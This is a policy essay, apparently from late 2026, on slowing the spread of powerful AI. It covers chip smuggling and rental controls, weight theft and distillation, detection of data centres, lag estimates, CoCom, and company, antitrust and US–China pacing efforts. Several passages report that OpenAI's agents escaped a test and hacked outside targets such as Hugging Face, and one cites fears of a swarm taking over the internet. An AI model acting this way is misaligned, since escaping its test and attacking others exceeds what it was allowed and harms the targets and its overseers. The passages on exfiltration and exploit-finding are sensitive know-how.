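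Nobody knows how many chips have been smuggled into China. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) traced 50 suspicious shipments worth about $13.4 million, but could only count what appeared in public records and trade data. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian customs figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz's broader estimate, reported in Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*, puts all smuggling up to the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. For comparison, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's total supply at about 2.8 million in April 2026.

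Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which was generally legal until recently. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule, in force from 19 November, that requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese firms access to the equivalent of more than about 760 H100s. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that each additional tenth of this rented supply the rule stops would delay China by a little over a month by the end of 2028, so stopping half would delay it by around six months. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which videos to show people, and officials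 will have to determine whether firms claiming this exemption are telling the truth.

Licensed sales have been a smaller source of chips for China. The United States now considers sales of the H200, which is less powerful than Nvidia's best chip, case by case and with a 25% tariff. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had arrived by November. China's government also holds down demand because it wants its companies to buy from Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

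Chipmaking machines are easier to control than chips because the most advanced ones weigh well over a hundred tonnes and need the manufacturer's engineers to keep them running. But Heim describes blacklisted Chinese companies building physical bridges to neighbouring facilities that could still buy restricted equipment.

All this has not kept banned chips away from China's best models. The researcher Will DePue examined published models for traces of the hardware that trained them. He found signs of Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips in models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, though the companies may have rented the chips abroad (Fernholz, *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*).

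Heim argues that chip controls have slowed China substantially, but that they limit a country's AI industry more than they limit a single training run. A country with few chips can still use most of them to train one good model, but it then can't run many copies. Seizing power by replacing an army and a civil service with AI would take enormous numbers of copies, so chip controls should do more against an outsider that wants to govern with AI than against one that wants a single model to help it break into a power grid.

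### Models that leave the building

An outsider that steals a trained model needs chips only to run it. A developer can encrypt the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), limit which employees can reach them, and restrict how fast data can leave its servers. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun restricting the speed of outgoing data. The Chinese model Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and a thief could copy a model that size in three and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. At a hundredth of that speed, copying it would take two weeks, which gives the owner a fair chance of noticing.

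A thief has to succeed only once, and AI is making hackers better. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack. An outsider could deliberately aim similar agents at a leader's servers.

Outsiders can get many models without stealing them, because developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Most leading Chinese companies do this, and so does Amazon. No one can take back a published model. A coalition would have to stop its own members' companies from publishing dangerous models, and those companies would lose one of their main ways of attracting users.

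Running these models is harder than downloading them. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, lists 64 or more chips for serving Kimi K3. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. A small armed group might therefore be much further behind than the published models are, unless it can rent a few servers under a false name.

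Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, gives an outsider much of that model's ability without a copy of the model itself. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes this experiment and reports Anthropic's finding that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

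The American companies have responded by hiding their models' full reasoning and looking for customers who seem to be collecting answers for distillation. Anthropic says this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99% and may cost it 5–7% of its revenue. It also expects attackers to find ways around the new safeguards. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes a grey market that resells access to Claude, Anthropic's model, through foreign accounts. Some resellers also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding the reasoning does little to prevent distillation of programming skills, because the customer still sees the code and the model's steps, and can test whether the code works.

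Copying the leaders' models helps outsiders catch up more than it helps them get ahead. ByteDance's founder forbade its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, one reported reason was that copying Claude might close the gap but would make it hard to overtake. An outsider that depends on distillation will usually have a weaker version of a model the leaders already have. It could still get ahead by using that model to automate its own research, but it would need chips to run the experiments.

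Developers can also keep their strongest models from the public, which prevents other companies from training their own models on the outputs. ChinaTalk argues that holding models back for another six months would deprive Chinese companies of about six months of new training material. Withholding models doesn't stop these companies from developing similar ones themselves. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* predicted that China would match Mythos, Anthropic's withheld model, within months.

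### Finding and destroying data centres

If an outsider gets enough chips anyway, the leaders have to find them. Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, intelligence work, whistleblowers, surprise inspections and measurements of power use. Power use can be revealing because a hundred thousand H100s draw about 70 megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as a small city. Grunewald gives the example of a Bangkok firm that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Those servers would need more than 100 megawatts, while all of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred.

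Even large numbers of chips can be hard to trace. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia audited it in late 2025, about 50,000 were missing. Nvidia told American officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the US government had been investigating since 2024. If a coalition took this long to find out whether 50,000 chips were in the right country, it could easily miss an outsider's project.

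Small clusters are even harder to detect. A thousand H100s use less than a megawatt, which could pass for a factory's power use, and could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about 12 days. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 in four years, for a training run of the same length. Inspectors using power meters and satellites would then have to find a site the size of an ordinary office building.

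Once the leaders have found a project, they can attack it. Bombs or sabotage would destroy chips that the outsider might need years to replace, especially if export controls were working. Copies of the model stored elsewhere would survive, as would the researchers' knowledge. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger, secret nuclear programme, and inspectors discovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Force is also a poor option against an outsider with nuclear weapons, or against criminals who rent chips in a dozen countries whose governments have done nothing wrong.

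### How long the followers take to catch up

How far the followers lag behind the best public models reflects the combined effect of these measures. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long a downloadable model takes to match a proprietary model's earlier score.

The table also shows each lag as a gap in ability. The evaluation organisation METR measures an AI system's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the system completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If a follower is L months behind, the leader's horizon is therefore 2^(L/3.6) times as long as the follower's.

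| Date | Follower | Lag | Leader's advantage in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2026 (Mozilla) | Best downloadable models | 4.4 months | 2.3 times |
| Early November 2026 (80,000 Hours) | Best Chinese models | 6.5 months | 3.5 times |
| 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, China | 93 days | 1.8 times |
| 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo, United States | 177 days | 3.1 times |

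A six-month lag means a gap of about 3.2 times in the length of task a model can manage, and a one-year lag means a gap of about ten times. The best public models manage tasks of up to 27 hours, so a follower six months behind would manage tasks of about eight and a half hours, and one a year behind would manage less than three hours.

These lags come from different tests, and they probably understate how far behind the followers are. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag in hacking than the general measures show for downloadable models. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the American lead because US companies wait longer before releasing their best models. But Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that these task lengths greatly overstate what AI can do in real work, where progress has been slower. If real ability doubled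 only every 7.2 months, a six-month lag would put the leader ahead by a factor of 1.8.

The lag also depends on the leaders' speed. American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead, according to an estimate that ChinaTalk cites. Chinese companies make up about half of that through distillation. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore ask what would happen to the gap if the leaders slowed down. Followers would first catch up with the models they could copy, then advance only as fast as their own chips and researchers allow. An outsider with few of either might make little progress.

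### Why a lag only delays some dangers

Suppose a model becomes able to shut down a country's hospitals once it can carry out a 100-hour hacking project. When the leader reaches that level, a follower six months behind can manage a project of about 32 hours. Six months later, the follower reaches 100 hours and the leader more than 300. The leader is still six months ahead, but that doesn't make an unprotected hospital any safer. The same is true of a model that can help someone make a pathogen. Each year more outsiders will cross such a fixed threshold, and export controls can only affect when they do.

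Other dangers depend on how far outsiders are behind the leaders. To defeat a leader's army, an outsider needs better weapons than the leader has, or at least a surprise. If it always stays six months behind with far fewer chips, it may never get either. A lasting lead is most useful against dangers of this kind, and an attempt to take control of a major state is usually one of them. But a model that the leaders consider obsolete might be enough for an outsider to overpower a small neighbour that has no advanced AI.

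In 1949 the United States and its European allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Members agreed on lists of restricted goods, and any member could veto an exception. But no treaty bound them, and each government enforced the controls on its own companies.

In the best-known breach, Toshiba Machine of Japan shipped the Soviet Union eight large milling machines between 1982 and 1984, and the Norwegian arms manufacturer Kongsberg supplied their computer controls. The machines could shape submarine propellers precisely enough to make them quieter. The export papers described simpler equipment. An employee of a Japanese trading company reported the sale to CoCom in 1985, but Japanese officials accepted Toshiba Machine's denials, and the scandal didn't become public until 1987. The sale was worth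 about $17 million, while American estimates of the cost of regaining the lost advantage were in the billions. Soviet submarines had already begun to get quieter, though, and a Norwegian inquiry found that firms in several other CoCom countries had made similar sales.

As in the chip cases, there were false papers, a company with a good reason to sell, and a government slow to suspect its own exporters. Still, Soviet computing stayed well behind the West's until the Soviet Union collapsed, partly because Soviet planners had told engineers to copy Western chips exactly. CoCom didn't have to stop every sale to preserve a lead in quality. It closed in 1994, and under the looser arrangement that replaced it, no member can veto another's exports.

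Leaked models would threaten an AI coalition more than leaked chips threatened CoCom. A Soviet engineer with a smuggled chip still had to build a factory to make more, which was the hard part, whereas someone with a smuggled model can copy it in hours. A coalition could therefore tolerate many leaks of chips, just as CoCom survived Toshiba's violation of its export rules, but one leak of a sufficiently dangerous model might be enough to defeat the coalition's controls.

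### Using the delay to build defences

People who favour restraint can reply that a delay is enough. If the leaders know six months in advance what outsiders will be able to do, they can use their own models to prepare. Anthropic tried this when it gave selected organisations early access to Mythos. Amodei makes a similar argument about keeping control of AI. He says an extra year or two of work on today's models before they reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

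This works only if defenders can act on what they learn before the followers catch up. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM 5.3, a downloadable Chinese model, broke into six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It found the security flaws by studying fixes that the developers had written but that had not yet reached users.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders use a stronger model to find 90 of the 100 flaws in a piece of software, and that every two months half of the computers still unpatched receive the fixes. After six months, an attacker who knew all 100 flaws would find an average of about 21 still open on each computer. After a year there would be about 11, including the 10 that the defenders never found. More time helps, but beyond a certain point defenders gain more from a better search.

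The reply assumes that the number of serious flaws is limited, that a defender with a better model can find most of them, and that people will install the repairs. This is plausible for a browser that updates itself, but less so for the old machines in a hospital or a water plant, which may go years without an update. Defence against a pathogen is slower still, because someone has to test a vaccine, manufacture it and persuade people to take it, while an attacker needs only one successful release.

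Leaders who spend time on defence can also use up the lead that gave them that time. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's warning that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Leaders could lose less of their lead by using more of their chips for defence while still developing new models, though followers could copy those models. Leaders would also have to share the resulting defences widely, because an outsider looking for a state to take over would probably start with one that the leaders had not protected.

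## Whether AI companies and governments will commit

A coalition needs leaders who are able to restrain others and willing to make sacrifices for it. In 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies said they were prepared to slow down, and the American and Chinese governments agreed to talk about the risks of AI. Almost none of these promises are legally binding.

### What the companies promised

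On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped from a test and hacked other companies. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories wrote that the world had no tools for slowing all the leading developers together, and asked the US government to support an international effort to create some.

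Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later. They didn't promise to slow down or ask their employers to. A few went further, including Leo Gao of OpenAI. Quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, he compared the coming growth in AI capabilities to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and thought people would have to slow the race to survive it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped word the statement and that he had discussed the need for pacing with the White House.

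The signatories said competition kept any company from slowing down alone. They may be right, but a company that didn't want to slow down could say the same, and Karnofsky doubts that everyone in the industry is racing reluctantly.

Amodei published a plan of his own on 12 September. He had two reasons for urgency. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had shown how fanatically a large group of them could pursue a goal. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He doesn't want developers to stop training models. They would take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps:

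1. Each leading company admits "embedded evaluators", outside experts with roughly an employee's access, who check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

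Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The other two steps depend on competitors and governments. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied favourably in public on the day the essay appeared, according to Newsday's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). OpenAI later promised to admit embedded evaluators too.

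On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his new name for AI) with Musk, the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president. The executives promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of this work. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that nobody can enforce the accord in court, and that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing.

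By November, Amodei was asking for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, and rules for pacing the frontier as a whole. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and has taken other first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. It hopes to formalise these steps over time.

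| Promise or proposal | Who made it | Legal force | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff statement, July | More than 1,200 employees | None | None, but it requests tools for setting one |
| Embedded evaluators, September | Anthropic, later OpenAI | None | None |
| White House accord, September | Six executives | None | None |
| Five principles, November | Amodei | Only if Congress passes them | Yes |

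Support that requires no sacrifice is weak evidence that a company is willing to slow down, because companies that intend to race can offer it too. As a made-up example, suppose half of all companies sincerely want to slow down. If all of them and 80% of the others sign a statement, a signatory has only a 56% chance of being sincere. If 60% of the sincere companies and only 10% of the others take a step that requires a large sacrifice, a company that takes it has an 86% chance of being sincere. Few of the steps companies took in 2026 required a large sacrifice. OpenAI did pause its training after the July incident, and Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, but each acted alone and could reverse its decision without anyone else's agreement.

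Even admitting evaluators has proved difficult. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, praises the commitment to do so but reports that companies have not given evaluators the same access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets. Weapons inspectors face the same difficulty when a state fears they will learn other secrets.

It is also unclear how far Amodei would go if competition were not an obstacle. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would not, fear of rivals isn't his only reason for racing. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would find this out.

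### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

If three leading companies agreed to wait six months before training more capable models, American courts might treat the agreement as a conspiracy against their customers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors may not agree to raise prices, and an agreement to improve their products more slowly can be unlawful for a similar reason, since customers get less for their money. Any company may legally slow down on its own, but the companies say competition prevents them from doing so.

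Good intentions are a poor defence for an agreement that limits competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule against its members competing for work on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court answered that defendants can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and that anyone who believes this should make that case to Congress.

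Competitors are much freer to lobby together for a law. If Congress imposed a speed limit, each company could obey it without making an agreement with the others. The legislation Amodei proposed in November would therefore largely avoid the problem that his second step raised in September.

In September he had instead asked the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Newsday quotes him. A waiver from the Justice Department might not have been enough, because customers can still sue even if the department promises not to prosecute.

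Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Musk's SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, accusing them of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Their main argument, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, is that the law doesn't let competitors decide among themselves that competition is "too dangerous". The engineers' case supports this argument.

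The antitrust complaint over the AI slowdown pact relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or secret witnesses. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's statement that OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption as a sign of intent. A day after Altman's statement, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

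The plaintiffs still have to show that there was an agreement. Four executives who favour the same policy haven't necessarily agreed with each other to adopt it, and none of the replies that Newsday describes set a date or a rate of progress. The weeks of private work may be better evidence, depending on what the companies discussed. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers got less than they otherwise would have, which may be difficult while AI is improving as fast as Kinniment and colleagues found.

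The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages. If ten million subscribers each lost $1 a month in value, their losses over a year would total $120 million, and the companies would owe $360 million if the plaintiffs won. The companies could afford that, but a win for the plaintiffs would also encourage more lawsuits. No ruling had been reported by early December, so it remains unsettled whether such a pact is legal.

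The suit may discourage cooperation even if it fails. Lawyers will probably advise executives to be vague about pacing and avoid naming limits, but by Weingast's reasoning, a coalition needs a clear line that every member recognises.

### Whether companies should police themselves

The plaintiffs' lawyer warned that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between companies controlled its safety. Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, has a similar objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks commercial ambition comes first, since Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He thinks all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and he expects the company to revise them whenever they get in its way.

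Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that the government requires banks to have supervisors, and that banks fear government fines. He argues that evaluators who earned a fifth as much as the people at the next desk would eventually apply for jobs at the company, and that if they earned the same, the money would come from people with a stake in the company's success. He thinks the evaluators would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's false accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

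Amodei's defenders can answer that he has asked for much more than self-regulation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he called for mandatory tests for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. In September he asked governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. Under the law he outlined in November, individual states could set stricter rules, and companies that obeyed the law could still face lawsuits for the harm they caused. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

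This answers Karpf's charge that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, though part of the answer came after Karpf wrote. The charge applies better to Trump. Asked why the rules in the White House accord weren't tougher, he replied that the chief executives "love" America, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

Karpf's worry about captured evaluators is harder to dismiss. A law that puts evaluators in every company also has to settle who pays them and who can fire them. Companies can also follow a law only on paper. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's frontier AI law and has another that it treats as the real one.

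A uniform speed limit would also favour whoever was ahead when it began. If Anthropic led by three months of progress and every company then had to advance at the same rate, nobody could overtake it. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to slow down without developers losing their commercial position, which he considers an advantage. The limit might still be good policy, but its benefit to the leading company is a strong reason for someone else to set it.

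### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Pacing AI development by law would need the American government's support, and Trump doesn't want to slow down. When the "super intelligence" accord was signed, he said that whoever wins the competition in super intelligence "wins", and that there probably won't be a second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. In November he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

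His administration has nevertheless held back leading American companies. Nolan recounts that Anthropic suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The government can therefore enforce limits on American developers. So far it has restricted who may use finished models but has not limited how quickly companies build new ones.

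Trump and Xi Jinping took a first step when they met in Washington in September. Their governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about serious incidents. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese version, also quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it isn't clear which incidents would count as serious or what each side would have to report. For example, the United States might not have had to mention the July attack by OpenAI's agents.

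On 10 November the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Sharing test methods wouldn't threaten that lead much and could help both governments recognise the same danger, but it wouldn't oblige either to hold back a model that failed.

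Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military operation that uses AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. China's account includes Xi's call for AI to remain under human control but no specific limits on weapons.

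Nobody has published rules for the Shenzhen agreement or a way to check them. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. A single approval could cover ten thousand strikes that no person had looked at. Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen agreement covers many more military decisions, if China understands it as Bessent does.

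Three days before the meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China also objects to the closed groups the United States has formed with its partners. Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. So each government is asking the other for help with safety while trying to reduce either its dependence on the other or the other's access to its technology.

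Amodei's plan has the same tension, because he wants international coordination with China but also wants to keep the export controls. Anthropic argues in a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028 that democracies must stay ahead and should mainly avoid making it easier for China to catch up. This is close to Amodei's 2024 entente proposal, with the important addition that the democracies would now limit their own speed.

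He wants both because American companies could lose their lead if they slowed down alone. If they halved their speed while Chinese companies kept theirs, a six-month lead would disappear in a year, and the Americans would have delayed their own progress by only six months. Export controls could make the lead last longer, and so could having fewer new American models for Chinese companies to copy. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, which would leave more room to slow down.

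China has little reason to join a pact that would preserve its inferior position. Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922 only because the stronger powers gave something up too. Amodei's plan doesn't seem to offer China a similar concession, so its government would probably join only if it feared losing control of AI enough to accept second place.

The Toda Peace Institute considers a coalition of democracies too narrow for risks on the scale Amodei describes. It proposes that the UN General Assembly begin work on verification, and that a body with wider legitimacy than any one coalition certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. The proposal might suit the many countries that neither leader has consulted, but Trump has ruled out this sort of regulation. He expects to meet Xi again at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν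 αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*.

### Who would be restrained

Most of the proposals of 2026 would restrain the leading companies and states themselves. Evaluators would work inside the leading companies, speed limits would apply to the most capable models, and the rule on military AI would bind the two strongest states. The proposals were largely a response to what the leaders' own systems had done. For example, OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, and no weaker actor had stolen them.

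The legally binding measures mostly restrain outsiders rather than the leaders themselves. An American company breaks the law if it rents too many advanced chips to a Chinese customer without a licence, but it breaks at most a promise if it trains a dangerous model too quickly. The coalition models would predict this, because a leader loses some sales by restraining an outsider but could lose its lead by limiting its own speed.

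Many AI executives have said they would accept limits if their competitors did, and they may well be sincere, since a company that planned to race regardless would be taking a risk by asking Congress to impose limits. The American government is the larger obstacle because it could make those limits binding and has chosen not to. China has agreed to talk and to give warnings, but its willingness to slow down is harder to judge because the United States hasn't offered to slow down with it.

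Neither leader has publicly promised to help the other stop a third party from seizing power with AI. Keeping the most capable models from non-state actors was on the American agenda for talks in May, but the dialogue announced in September is for exchanging views. The incident channel could still become useful for this. A leader that discovered a dangerous AI project in a third country could warn its rival, as the Soviet Union did about South Africa's test site. A working channel would let it do so within hours, though the rival government would still have to believe the warning.
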